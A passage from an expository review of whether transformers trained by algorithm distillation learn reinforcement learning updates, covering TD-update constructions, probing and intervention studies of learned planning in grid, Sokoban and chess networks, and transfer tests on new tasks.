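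In their construction, each column again describes one move, with φᵢ for the current pair and φᵢ⁺ for the next. An additional last column holds the number 1 and the current parameters w. The layer compares this last column with each move, and its weights make the strength of the match equal to

rᵢ₊₁ + γw·φᵢ⁺ − w·φᵢ

which is the TD error. Each move contributes its features φᵢ, multiplied by the step size and by this error. If a move earned a reward of 1, γ is 0.5, and the estimates for the current and next pairs are 0.5 and 0.8, the error is 1 + 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.9. With a step size of 0.2, the move adds 0.18φᵢ to the sum. The layer divides the sum by the number of moves and adds the result to w, which completes the SARSA update.

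Actor-critic methods, the group that includes A3C, also have separate parameters for the policy. To update these, the layer needs the direction of parameter change that would make each chosen action more likely. Liang and Lai computed this direction in advance and included it in the input. When they supplied only the raw policy features, the trained transformer no longer recovered the exact policy update.

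The transformer outputs new parameters and never chooses an action. An ordinary program uses the parameters to act for 20 steps, then assembles the next input.

### Training with a teacher that shows the update

To train the transformer, Liang and Lai calculated the correct update for every input and minimized

½‖w_transformer − w_SARSA‖²

The next input then contained the teacher's parameters, so the transformer's mistakes did not carry over from one step to the next during training.

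They proved that if the weights start close enough to a correct solution, training converges to one exponentially fast. They describe this as the first convergence guarantee for in-context reinforcement learning. The guarantee requires the features, rewards and parameters to be bounded. The parameters in the training inputs must also vary in every direction, as must two summaries of the recorded moves, one of which weights each move by its TD error. Without this variation, some errors in the weights would not affect the loss.

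The last condition is that errors in the layer's two weight matrices must not almost cancel out, because wrong weights could then give nearly correct outputs. Liang and Lai measure the worst cancellation with a number that must stay below 1, and they estimate it at 0.885 for their tasks. This meets the condition, but the theorem covers a smaller starting region as the number gets closer to 1. The theorem also assumes that training steps are infinitely small and that certain blocks of the matrices start at zero.

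The experiments used the same zero blocks but started the other blocks from small random numbers. The tasks were random problems with nine states and four actions. In the table, "match" is the cosine similarity between the trained weights that calculate the TD error and the constructed weights, where 1 means they are equal up to scale. Returns are averages over 100 new problems.

| Training tasks | SARSA match | SARSA return | Actor-critic match | Actor-critic return |
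|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.411 | 0.30 | 0.571 | 0.08 |
| 500 | 0.980 | 0.37 | 0.973 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 0.997 | 0.40 | 0.993 | 0.32 |
| 5,000 | 1.000 | 0.41 | 1.000 | 0.39 |
| Teacher | | 0.42 | | 0.39 |

With 500 training tasks, the actor-critic weights already looked nearly right, but the return was less than half the teacher's. Small errors can accumulate over the evaluation's 3,000 updates, so a model with nearly the right weights may still behave differently.

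With full training, the network had clearly learned the update rule, not just the tasks. The SARSA network also matched its teacher on a small grid with a cliff, though it had never trained on a grid. In a separate run on versions of MountainCar, where a car must build speed to climb a hill, training again recovered the construction almost exactly, but it needed 10,000 tasks.

### Softmax attention and chains of thought

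The transformers in algorithm distillation use softmax attention, so Liang and Lai's comparison of attention types is especially relevant. They repeated the SARSA experiment with 5,000 tasks and the same teacher.

| Attention | Heads | Return on new problems |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 0.404 |
| ReLU | 1 | 0.219 |
| ReLU | 2 | 0.402 |
| Softmax | 1 | 0.110 |
| Softmax | 2 | 0.136 |
| SARSA teacher | | 0.403 |

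In Liang and Lai's construction, the match between two columns is the TD error, which can be negative. Softmax turns all matches into positive weights that add up to 1, so it loses the distinction between outcomes that were better than expected and those that were worse. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, but one head can handle the positive errors and another the negative ones. Liang and Lai conclude that a network shown the correct update may not learn it, because the architecture must also be able to represent that update.

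Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Attention*, used a different arrangement that works with softmax. The match measures how similar two states are, and the values that attention averages contain the TD errors. Each layer then adjusts a state's estimated value by a weighted average of errors, mostly from similar states. They proved that the estimates improve with depth if every state gives more than (1 + γ)/2 of its weight to its own visits, which is 95% when γ is 0.9. A three-layer network with some weights fixed at zero in advance developed the expected pattern when trained on random Boyan chains. The paper covers only value estimation and leaves the choice of actions to future work.

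A network can perform more updates than it has layers if it can write down intermediate results. In *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (Xie, Chandra and colleagues, 2026), a single linear-attention layer generates a revised w, adds it to the context and reads it back at the next step. Each generated step performs one TD update on the same recorded moves. The error shrinks geometrically to a floor that is roughly inversely proportional to the amount of experience in the context. Networks trained on 5,000 random chains, with 16 generated steps each, again learned weights close to the constructed ones.

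Both 2026 papers also prove that their constructed weights are a global minimum of a training loss, in the limit of many layers or many generated steps. The loss cannot be negative and approaches zero for these weights. However, any other weights that bring it to zero are equally good, and the proofs do not show which weights training reaches.

### How much of this applies to algorithm distillation?

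Wang and colleagues seem too quick to call it unsurprising that a network trained to imitate a reinforcement learning algorithm ends up implementing it. Zisman and colleagues obtained in-context improvement by training a network to imitate an oracle that did not learn, and Liang and Lai's softmax networks failed to learn SARSA even from explicit updates.

The known constructions would also be hard to fit into the transformer of Laskin and colleagues, which has four layers and represents each position with 64 numbers. Liang and Lai's SARSA input needs 3d + 2 numbers per column for d features. Dark Room has 81 squares and five actions, so a separate feature for each of the 405 square-action pairs would take 3 × 405 + 2 = 1,217 numbers. With 64 numbers, the input can hold at most 20 features. The network would have to represent all 405 pairs with those 20 features or arrange the computation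 differently.

The network's depth is also a problem. With one TD update per layer and a separate feature for each square, four layers would carry credit back four moves, but a corner of Dark Room is eight moves from the centre. The network may also need a layer to bring each observation, action and reward together. A learned update is still possible, because features shared between squares would spread credit faster, and Wang and colleagues also constructed a TD(λ) version that passes credit back several moves in one layer. But the distilled transformer can't use a chain of thought to get more updates, because it can only write actions into its context.

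The training data differ even more in how much information they give about each update. Liang and Lai's SARSA network is trained on the correct new values of all 36 parameters after every update, while a distilled transformer is trained to predict one action at a time. Suppose an update raises the probability of an action from 0.20 to 0.21, while the other four share the rest equally. A network that misses this change has an average loss only about 0.0003 higher per step, out of a total of 1.6. Working out where a trained agent is heading reduces the loss far more. If the agent makes a particular move with probability 0.8 and each of the other four with probability 0.05, a network that predicts these probabilities has an average loss of 0.78, compared with 1.6 if it treats all five moves as equally likely. Training therefore rewards task inference much more strongly than calculating individual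 updates. Over many episodes the small changes add up, and thinned histories make them easier to detect, but a network could still predict this progress without calculating the updates behind it.

The convergence theorem also assumes that the input contains everything the teacher used, but each A3C history leaves out the other 99 actors.

Liang and Lai could confirm that their network performed SARSA by looking at two matrices, because they had designed the input and knew what each block of weights should do. A distilled transformer develops its own internal representation over several layers, so researchers have no known matrix to compare its weights with. None of these experiments examined the weights of a transformer trained to predict actions from learning histories.

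## What has been found inside trained in-context reinforcement learners?

Laskin and colleagues looked only briefly inside their distilled transformers. An appendix to their paper shows attention maps from five training runs. An attention map records how much weight each position in the context gives to every earlier position. The researchers made one map per run after 200 steps, when four 50-step episodes had just filled the context, and another after 1,900 steps, or 38 episodes. When predicting an action, the networks attended to steps from several earlier episodes.

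The context-length experiment had already suggested this, and all four explanations require it. The maps mark rewards in colour, but the paper doesn't measure whether rewarded steps receive more attention than others.

An attention map also shows only which positions a head reads from. If a rewarded step has an attention weight of 0.6 but its value vector is close to zero, it contributes almost nothing. From the second layer on, each position already contains information gathered from others, so a head that attends to step 120 may be retrieving information about step 40.

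There appears to be no published circuit-level study of a transformer trained by algorithm distillation, meaning one that identifies which heads and layers compute which quantities and confirms by intervention that the actions depend on them. Zisman and colleagues' experiments with built-in match-and-copy heads offer an indirect hint. The heads improved performance on an image version of Dark Room, but when the researchers shuffled the matches so that the heads copied from the wrong steps, the score fell to 0.51, about the same as the 0.52 for ordinary algorithm distillation. The gain had therefore come from correct matching. However, a network that benefits from such a mechanism would not necessarily have developed it without it being built in. Better evidence about mechanisms comes from other kinds of network.

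### Decoding and intervention

To decode a quantity, researchers train a small model, called a probe, to predict it from a network's activations. If a simple probe succeeds on new tasks, the activations contain the information in an accessible form. But as the untrained networks of Mikulik and colleagues illustrate, the network may not use that information, and the probe may have picked up a different quantity that correlates with the intended one. Comparisons with untrained networks and with the raw input help to show how much of the probe's accuracy is due to the probe itself.

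In an intervention, researchers change some activations or block some attention and observe the output. This can show that the network depends on a component. But almost any damage makes a network worse, so a drop in performance means little without a comparison. If nothing changes, the network may be able to get the same information another way. The most convincing interventions produce a specific change in behavior that the researchers predicted, because random damage would rarely have that effect.

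### Finding the way after a single reward

In *From Memories to Maps*, Ching Fang and Kanaka Rajan used both methods on small decision-pretrained transformers, which learn to predict the best action from a record of interactions. Their networks had three layers and represented each position with 512 numbers. Each position in the record held one memory, made up of a state, an action, the next state and the reward. The agent's current state came last. The records came from random walks, so the networks never had to explore.

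One task was a 5×5 grid with a hidden reward. The agent saw each square as a list of ten numbers, whereas the agent in Dark Room received coordinates. The lists changed from task to task, but neighbouring squares always had similar ones. The other task used mazes shaped like binary trees, with the reward at the end of a branch. At each junction the agent could stay, go back towards the root, or take the left or right branch. Some branches were missing in the training mazes, while the test maze was a complete tree with seven levels and 127 states.

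On test grids with new goals and new lists of numbers, a network reached nearly the maximum return once its record contained a single reward, even from squares at least six steps away. Two standard Q-learning agents, trained to convergence on the same records, did worse. This is unsurprising because the network had already trained on many similar grids and the Q-learning agents had not.

The network also took shortcuts. Fang and Rajan gave it a record of a roundabout route to the goal, using two layouts and 100 sets of state descriptions for each. It took the shortest route in over 60% of tests, against 2% by chance, and often crossed squares missing from the record, so it was not replaying a remembered sequence of moves. A rule that returns to the rewarded square would also produce shortcuts if the agent knew its own coordinates, as it does in Dark Room, but here the network had to work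 out the layout. The similarity between neighbouring squares probably helped, because it was the only clue to where an unrecorded square was.

In the tree maze, the network had a different advantage over table-based Q-learning. The two did about equally well from states that the random walk had visited before finding a reward, but Q-learning did worse from states visited only after the last reward. The record contained no route from those states to the reward, so Q-learning could not pass any value back to them, whereas the network had learned that moves are reversible.

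### Testing for learned values

If the network worked like a standard value-based learner, it should represent the value of the current state. Fang and Rajan defined this value as γᵈ, where d is the number of moves to the goal, and trained linear probes to predict it.

In the grid, the probes predicted the value accurately, but they were even more accurate when d was the straight-line distance to the goal, although the agent can't move diagonally. For example, a square four columns from the goal and a square two columns and two rows away are both four moves from it, so with γ = 0.8 both have a value of 0.41. In a straight line, the second square is only 2.8 units away, which gives 0.53. The network's activations seem to represent the square's position, which also gives its rough distance from the goal.

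In the tree maze, the probes worked only within two or three steps of the reward. A trip from one end of the tree to another can take 12 moves, so this signal could not guide the agent for most of the way.

These results count against an ordinary value function over states, but they don't exclude every form of value learning. A linear probe can miss a value that the network stores in a more complicated form. An agent can also choose a move by representing only which action is better, without representing the value of its current state.

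### Testing for path planning

An agent that plans a route when it acts should need its memories of the states along the way. Fang and Rajan tested this with attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input contributes to an output. They removed the actions from the record, restored them in 20 small steps, and added up how strongly the preferred output responded to each memory. Memories near the current state and near the goal mattered, but those in between mattered little or not at all.

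They then blocked the current position from attending to any memory of a given state, one layer at a time. In both tasks, the network still chose correctly without access to the states between it and the goal. In the grid, it did worse only when the second layer could not attend to memories near the current square or the goal.

The result is more informative for the tree, because it has only one direct route between any two states and a planner would have to retrieve all of it. A grid offers many routes between two squares, so losing one square may not spoil a plan. Fang and Rajan conclude that the network uses neither standard value learning nor path planning when it chooses an action.

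### An angle and a set of tags

For the grid, they propose that the network builds a map from the record, calculates the angle from its current square to the goal, and moves in that direction. By the second layer, probes could read off both the angle and the current position, with a total error of less than one square for the position. The blocking experiment also points to the second layer, where the network needed memories of both ends of the route. This strategy takes little computation and works well in an empty grid, but it could send the agent into a dead end if there are walls.

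The tree maze has no useful angles, but it allows another shortcut. Only six of its 127 states, those on the path from the root to the reward, require a left or right turn. From every other state except the reward itself, the agent should go back towards the root. Fang and Rajan propose that the network tags memories on this path. In their account, if any memory of the current state has a tag, the network reads the correct turn from it. Otherwise it goes back one level.

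Several findings support this account. Without reward information, the network nearly always headed for the root. Using probes, the researchers could identify which memories lay on the path. The output hardly changed when they let the current position in the last layer attend only to memories of the current state, or only to memories on the path, but it got worse when they kept only memories off the path.

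The memories also contained the reverse of each recorded move, probably because a position can attend only to earlier positions. A memory can therefore carry a tag only if it comes from the moment of the reward or later. The reward sits at a dead end, so an agent that leaves it has to climb back along the same path. Its memories of that climb are upward moves, and the network needs their reverse to choose the correct turn on the way down.

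Fang and Rajan analysed only the best of their trained networks for each task. In the tree maze, a six-layer network and one without similar descriptions for neighbouring states gave the same attribution pattern. The proposed strategies fit the evidence well, but they did not identify a complete circuit that shows how the weights create the map or the tags.

### Does computation stored in memory count as planning?

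The tests for path planning cover only what the current position retrieves when the network has to act. By then, the memories have already exchanged information. In the tree maze, the network seems to connect moves backwards from the reward to the root, and the tags record this connected path. So the network could have worked out a route in advance and looked up one step when it needed to act.

Whether that is planning depends on the definition. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) defines planning as forming sequences of future actions, evaluating them by predicting their consequences, and letting them influence what the agent does. The tagged path is a sequence of future actions and influences the agent's choices, but there is little sign that the network evaluates it. The tree has only one direct path from the root to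 the reward, so the network never has to compare two routes. The 2019 definition of an optimizer requires a search among candidates, and the tags are weak evidence of such a search. The grid strategy is weaker evidence still, because it uses an angle rather than a route.

A distilled transformer could store intermediate results in its context in the same way, so examining only its current step could miss earlier planning.

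### Temporal-difference signals in a language model

The evidence for a learned update is more direct in a language model. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, searched Llama 3 70B for temporal-difference (TD) errors, which measure how much better or worse a step turned out than expected. Llama had learned to predict text and had not been trained on these tasks.

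Llama represents each token with 8,192 numbers per layer, and a single number often helps represent several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express these numbers as a combination of a few active features. They then compared the features with the quantities a Q-learning program would compute from the same experience.

In the first task, Llama chose left or right, which led to one of two states without a reward, and then chose again for a reward. Llama often learned the best policy within 30 episodes, the first seven of which were random moves. A Q-learning model explained its choices better than a model that considered only immediate rewards, and much better than one that repeated frequent actions.

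One feature in the 34th of Llama's 80 blocks had a correlation of 0.58 with the TD error. Switching it off made Llama perform worse and behave less like a Q-learner. Switching off the feature least correlated with the TD error did not make Llama behave less like a Q-learner. When Demircan and colleagues instead forced the TD feature to a strongly negative value, later features became less correlated with action values and TD errors.

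The second task resembled the training task in algorithm distillation. Llama predicted the next moves of Q-learning agents from records of their practice on a 5×5 grid. Its predictions improved as the record grew, but were worse when the researchers kept the moves and replaced the rewards with random ones, so Llama was not just continuing a familiar sequence. Switching off four features, each with a correlation of at least 0.75 with the TD error, clearly reduced its accuracy, while switching off the least correlated features from the same blocks had very little effect.

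These interventions show that Llama uses something closely related to TD errors, but not that it adds the errors to stored values, as the hand-built transformers of Xie and colleagues do. A correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation, and a feature that only signals surprising rewards would also correlate with the TD error and affect performance. A stricter test would be whether a larger error signal for one action raises that action's estimated value by a corresponding amount. Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no circuit-level account of how the signals arise, and that their autoencoders are specific to each task.

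Their third experiment used no rewards. Llama read a random walk through a network of 15 linked items and predicted the next item. It again had a feature resembling a TD error, this time for predictions about which items would come up later. Switching that feature off reduced accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%. A TD signal can therefore help a network predict sequences, and finding one doesn't imply that the network is trying to obtain reward.

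Other work has examined how language models process scores in the prompt. *Reward Is Enough* (2025) measured attention in Qwen3-32B during a writing task in which earlier responses had received a score of 1 or 10. Of 2,048 attention heads, 597 paid significantly more attention to either the high-scoring or the low-scoring responses, compared with about 100 expected by chance. These are only correlations, and the two groups of responses may differ in other ways that attract attention. *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient* (2026) intervenes by erasing the activations at the scores, layer by layer, and measures how far this weakens the link between a response's score and the change in its probability. This can show that scores influence the output, but many mechanisms besides a policy-gradient update would pass the same test.

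### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

The best evidence of internal search comes from game-playing networks. None of them was trained by algorithm distillation. They can see the whole board and don't have to discover a hidden goal through reward, so they can start planning at once.

Bush and colleagues studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8×8 grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The agent was a three-layer recurrent network that ran three times before every move. It learned by ordinary reinforcement learning, without a built-in model of the game or a planning program.

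The researchers trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Each probe was given only the 32 numbers that the network kept for the square. These probes did far better than probes given the board itself, and together their predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, and in some examples the agent dropped a blocked route and formed a longer one. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the decoded plans became more accurate.

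Bush and colleagues then changed the plans. They built levels with a short and a long route, added the probes' vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and added a vector for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The table compares how often the agent solved the level by the long route with these vectors and with random vectors of similar size.

| Layer | Agent took long route | Random vectors | Agent pushed box by long route | Random vectors |
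|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The intervention specified only the start of the long route, and the agent worked out the rest. This is much stronger evidence than a drop in performance. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, because it is mainly examples of a decoded plan improving.

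Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced part of this process to the weights of a similar agent. They found that certain channels of the network's memory represent directions of movement, so that activity on a square in the "right" channel means a box there will go right. Some weights extend these paths one square at a time. Obstacles produce negative activity that travels back along a path and erases its last few steps. Where paths conflict, the more active one suppresses the other.

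Erasing the stored contents of the 59 channels that hold paths lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Taufeeque and colleagues also used their account to extend the agent's abilities. The agent had trained only on 10×10 boards, but it solved a 40×40 level after they strengthened the path-extending weights by a factor of 1.4. The competition between paths comes close to the 2019 definition, since the network generates alternatives and keeps one. It is less clear whether the strength of a path's activity counts as an explicitly represented objective.

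### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess offers a closer parallel to algorithm distillation. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examines the transformer that suggests moves in the engine Leela Chess Zero. It was trained to imitate the results of a tree search, in which a program explores many possible continuations. Its training data, like a distilled transformer's, contained another procedure's choices but not the calculations behind them.

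Jenner and colleagues collected 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network did not. For each, they made a slightly altered position in which the best move was different, choosing changes that barely affected the weaker network. They ran Leela on the original position, but replaced its activations for one square with those from the altered position. The square the player would move to after the opponent's reply was among those that mattered most. Replacing its activations in the tenth layer reduced the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Among squares not involved in the move, the follow-up or the alteration, the largest effect averaged 0.55.

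A probe could predict this later move with 92% accuracy, against 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. The researchers also found an attention head that carries information from the square of the later move to the square of the immediate one. These results show that Leela looks ahead to future moves in at least some positions. Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares several lines of play, which they would call search. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports evidence that Leela considers alternative lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead.

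Leela doesn't always play the move its look-ahead finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activations after each layer into move probabilities. In thousands of puzzles, the correct move ranked first in a middle layer but not in the final output. The look-ahead mechanism worked as usual there, but later layers favoured safer moves, often over a winning sacrifice. When the researchers made Leela give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had got wrong in this way.

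Sandmann and colleagues tested these puzzles on the tree search that generates Leela's training data. The search put 93.1% of its weight on the correct move, so the training target did not cause the errors. They suspect that favoring safe moves worked well for Leela in ordinary games and carried over to positions where it was a mistake. A distilled transformer could likewise contain a planner or a learned update and still choose most of its actions by a simpler heuristic.

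## Does the improvement carry over to tasks of a new kind?

Researchers can also study a distilled transformer's computation without examining its internals, by changing the tasks. Q-learning assumes very little about its environment, so it still improves when the rules change. A network that carries out a similar update should also improve, while one that relies on task inference should do well within its task family and badly outside it, where none of its hypotheses is true. Transfer to an unfamiliar Atari game, which Marks's readers had imagined, would be hard to explain unless the network had learned a fairly general learning algorithm.

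Internal search is harder to test with transfer, because neither good nor poor transfer settles whether a model is searching. A planner that had learned how Dark Room works could find a route to any goal there, but it would fail if the action for "left" began to move the agent up, because it would still plan as if that action moved the agent left.

### How new is a new task?

The smallest change to a task is a new goal in a room used in training. Distilled transformers can handle this change in Dark Room and, for new pairings of key and door, in Key-to-Door, as all four explanations predict.

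Researchers can also keep the same tasks but change how often each one occurs, which reveals whether a network has learned to favor the most common answer. A larger change is to the dynamics, meaning what happens when the agent acts. For example, a robot may become heavier, or the controls may swap functions. Task inference works after such a change only if training included similar ones. The largest change is to a new domain with different observations and actions, as when a network trained on grids has to drive a car.

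The more a new task differs from the training tasks, the more the length of the context matters, whatever the mechanism. An agent that knew nothing about movement in Dark Room would have to try five actions on each of 81 squares, which takes at least 405 steps, but a context of four episodes holds only 80. To learn the room's dynamics from 80 steps, the agent would have to assume that a move has the same effect everywhere, and that assumption is knowledge about the task family.

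### The good arms change places

Laskin and colleagues used bandits with ten arms and 100 pulls to test a change in how often each kind of task appeared. The rewards lay mostly under odd-numbered arms in 95% of the training bandits and mostly under even-numbered arms in 95% of the test bandits. About one in twenty training bandits already had its rewards mostly under even-numbered arms, so the test bandits were not new in kind.

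The researchers scaled performance so that random play scores 0 and UCB, the source algorithm, scores 1. With the training frequencies, both the distilled transformer and RL² learned reliably. With the frequencies reversed, the transformer still did nearly as well as UCB, but RL² did not learn to solve the task. Expert distillation did poorly in both cases. It beat random play with the training frequencies, but a network could do that just by choosing odd arms more often.

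The difference between the transformer and RL² follows from their training. RL² learns to maximize reward, and trying the odd arms first earns more when the good arm is usually odd. The transformer learns to predict UCB, which tries every arm and then chooses based only on their payouts and how often it has pulled them, so renumbering the arms wouldn't change how it treats them. A good copy of UCB should therefore still work after the reversal, and a network that guessed "odd" whenever it was unsure would have mispredicted many of UCB's early pulls in training.

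The reversal should delay an agent that does infer the good arm from the training frequencies by roughly ten of its 100 pulls. Suppose one arm gives a reward on 90% of pulls and each of the other nine on 10%. Given the training frequencies, each odd arm starts with a 19% chance of being the good one, and each even arm with 1%. A pull without a reward divides an arm's odds, relative to the untried arms, by nine. After one failure, an odd arm is still about twice as likely as an untried even arm to be the good one, but after two it is less likely. An agent that always pulled the most likely arm would therefore try each odd arm about twice before turning to the even ones. UCB also needs ten pulls to try every arm once.

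With payouts like these, exact Bayesian inference would still have done fairly well after the reversal. RL² therefore seems to have failed because it habitually chose odd arms and training seldom corrected this. The transformer's success shows that it had no such habit, though it may still have had a mild bias toward odd arms.

The result also gives little evidence about whether the network searches. A network that copied UCB faithfully would compare ten scores before each pull, which is at least a very small search. But a network could instead stay with an arm while its rewards are high and otherwise switch to one it has tried less. Like UCB, this rule doesn't favor odd-numbered arms, and it might perform nearly as well.

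### A failure of memory

A network can fail on a changed task even if its way of learning would still work. Ma and colleagues showed this with a bandit task that has an interruption. The agent makes 50 pulls before the interruption, which is a stretch of random actions without reward, and 50 more on the same arms after it. The interruption lasted 50 steps in training and 0, 50, 100 or 200 steps in the tests.

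Without an interruption, all the distilled transformers matched UCB. A transformer with a short context lost its early experience during the interruption and had to explore again. One with a context longer than the training records still performed well after a 50-step interruption, but did much worse after 100 or 200 steps. Ma and colleagues also tested their own method, recurrent algorithm distillation, in which a second transformer compresses older experience into a fixed number of vectors. This model matched UCB even after interruptions of 100 and 200 steps.

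All three models had learned from UCB, and the arms behaved as before. With an interruption of 200 steps, a run lasts 300 steps, twice as long as any training record, and the long-context transformer evidently could not handle a run this long. The recurrent version succeeded, which suggests that the transformer had trouble retrieving old experience and that its rule for choosing arms was sound. The transformer's poor score alone might have been mistaken for evidence that it had learned a narrow rule.

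### From memorizing to learning

It is easier to study how many training tasks a network needs before it can learn new ones when the tasks don't involve actions and rewards. In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) gave a transformer a sequence of labelled images and had it label the next one. They made many tasks from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by multiplying the pixels by a random matrix and shuffling the labels for each task. A scrambled 3 might be labelled 7 in one task and 0 in another.

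With few training tasks, the transformer memorized them all. It labelled the first image of a sequence as accurately as the last, and it failed on new tasks. With more tasks, its accuracy rose over a sequence, but only for tasks from its training set. Kirsch and colleagues call this task identification. With still more tasks, accuracy also rose on new tasks, even on pictures of clothing, although the transformer had trained only on digits. This last stage required at least 8,192 training tasks and a sufficiently large network. Near the boundary of this stage, repeated training runs tended to end up clearly on one side or the other.

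The table shows how accurately three methods labelled the 100th image after seeing 99 examples. Guessing would score about 10%. The transformer and the LSTM had trained on scrambled digits, while gradient descent started from scratch on each task.

| Images | Transformer | Gradient descent | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 73.7% | 70.3% | 25.4% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 62.2% | 50.8% | 28.1% |
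| Japanese characters (KMNIST) | 53.4% | 37.9% | 18.1% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 19.4% | 14.8% | 12.1% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 14.6% | 10.2% | 11.1% |

A network that only identified training tasks could not have learned to label clothing. The transformer had acquired a fairly general way of learning, but this need not involve optimization. It could label a new image by averaging the labels of earlier images, giving more weight to similar ones. Attention is well suited to this. The method would become more accurate with more examples on many kinds of image, without comparing any candidate solutions. The new collections also differed less from the training data than their names suggest, because random mixing removes the shapes a person would use to tell a shoe from a digit.

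### Scrambled robots and random worlds

In *Towards General-Purpose In-Context Learning Agents* (2023), Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues applied the same idea to agents. They recorded PPO as it learned, kept only the data from policies spaced out over training (every third one, for example), and trained a transformer to predict the actions. This is algorithm distillation with thinned histories. To create more tasks, they transformed the observations and actions with random matrices, so a given input could stand for different joints or speeds in different tasks.

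Kirsch and colleagues report that the transformer then learned in context on control problems absent from its training, including Reacher (a jointed arm), Cartpole (balancing a pole) and HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner). They describe the results as early, and context length and training dynamics apparently still need to be worked out. If the results hold up, they are the broadest generalization to new tasks by a transformer of this type, and neither recall of a rewarded place nor inference over the training environments would explain them. After training on thousands of scrambled controls, the agent may have learned to find out what its controls do, which would be a general skill but not a complete reinforcement learning algorithm.

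Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large-Scale In-Context Reinforcement Learning by Meta-Training in Randomized Worlds*, went further by randomizing the environments themselves. A program generated worlds with a limited number of states and randomly set where each action leads and what reward it gives. To keep the worlds from being trivial, it made the most valuable states exponentially harder to reach by chance. The researchers trained a model called OmniRL only on these worlds, with up to 512,000 steps in one sequence, and report that it could then learn entirely different tasks.

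As in the image experiments, the number of tasks mattered. With at least 10,000 different worlds, the model learned new tasks, but with too few it only recognized familiar ones. The 8,192 tasks in the image experiments and the threshold for linear regression were of a similar size, but this may be a coincidence because the settings differ so much. Wang, Shao and colleagues also found that models that generalize more widely take longer to adapt. We would expect this from either a learned update or Bayesian inference with a broad prior, since an agent that assumes less needs more evidence.

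OmniRL is only indirect evidence about algorithm distillation, because it learned from records of seven kinds of behaviour to predict the best action, as a decision-pretrained transformer does. In slides on the same work, Wang, Shao and colleagues describe the kind of distillation that Laskin and colleagues used as ineffective for large-scale training.

### Nearly 30,000 tasks in one room

Training on many tasks doesn't guarantee good transfer. Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues (2024), in *XLand-100B*, recorded PPO agents learning 28,876 tasks in a small grid world. Each task has a hidden goal and up to nine hidden rules. One rule, for example, replaces two particular objects with a new one when they come close together. A smaller dataset has 10,000 tasks with goals but no rules. The objects change places whenever the world restarts, so returning to a rewarded square doesn't help, and the agent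 has to learn which objects matter. All the tasks share one underlying structure, a tree of rules that leads to the goal, so the test tasks were new combinations within a familiar kind of task.

On 1,024 new tasks, transformers distilled from the smaller dataset raised their average return from about 0.28 to 0.4 over 500 episodes. Transformers trained on the larger dataset reached a similar return faster. The PPO agents in the smaller dataset had finished at 0.92 on average. The transformers could not have improved by remembering a location, but they might have improved by remembering which object brought a reward.

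The low final score is weak evidence that the improvement doesn't carry over, because the transformer also struggled with complicated tasks from its own training data. The slow improvement in the training data may also have lowered the score. Each history in the smaller dataset runs to about 2,700 episodes, so a transformer that improved at the recorded pace would get through less than a fifth of a history in 500 episodes. Nikulin and colleagues could not get a decision-pretrained transformer to work at all on these data, which they attribute to its difficulty with environments the agent can only partly observe.

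### Changed physics and new tasks for robots

In *Vintix*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025) used algorithm distillation to train one 300-million-parameter model on 87 control tasks from four domains. They scored it on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is the performance of the demonstrator, an agent already trained for the task.

In one set of tests, the researchers changed the dynamics moderately. In MuJoCo, which simulates moving bodies, they raised or lowered gravity by 10% or made the surrounding medium more viscous. In the Industrial-Benchmark, which imitates the control of machines such as turbines, they trained with a parameter that affects the system's behaviour set between 0 and 75, then tested with it set between 80 and 100. Vintix nearly matched the demonstrators in both domains, but took longer to reach that level in MuJoCo and ended slightly lower in the Industrial-Benchmark.

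New tasks for familiar robots were much harder. Vintix scored 47% at unlocking a door with a robot arm and 31% at opening a door inwards with two robot hands. It did no better than random play at picking objects out of a bin, and worse than random at handling a kettle. Polubarov and colleagues concluded that the model could not yet handle significantly new tasks. They pointed out that earlier work on much simpler problems had used far more training tasks.

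This pattern fits task inference quite well. A slightly heavier robot resembles one from training, so the model can treat it as a familiar case, but a kettle task may not closely resemble any of the 87 tasks. But a learned update that worked only on familiar kinds of movement would produce the same pattern.

Vintix's improvement from episode to episode is also ambiguous. Its training data came from a version of noise distillation that blends each action with a random one, while ε falls from 1 to 0:

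action = (1 − ε) × demonstrator's action + ε × random action

Vintix also has a separate input network for each group of tasks that share the same observations and actions. The MuJoCo tasks differ from one another in both, so the choice of input network can identify the task before the first action. A model that used this information and reproduced the fading noise in its training data would seem to learn, even if it didn't use the rewards.

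### A larger model and 46 held-out tasks

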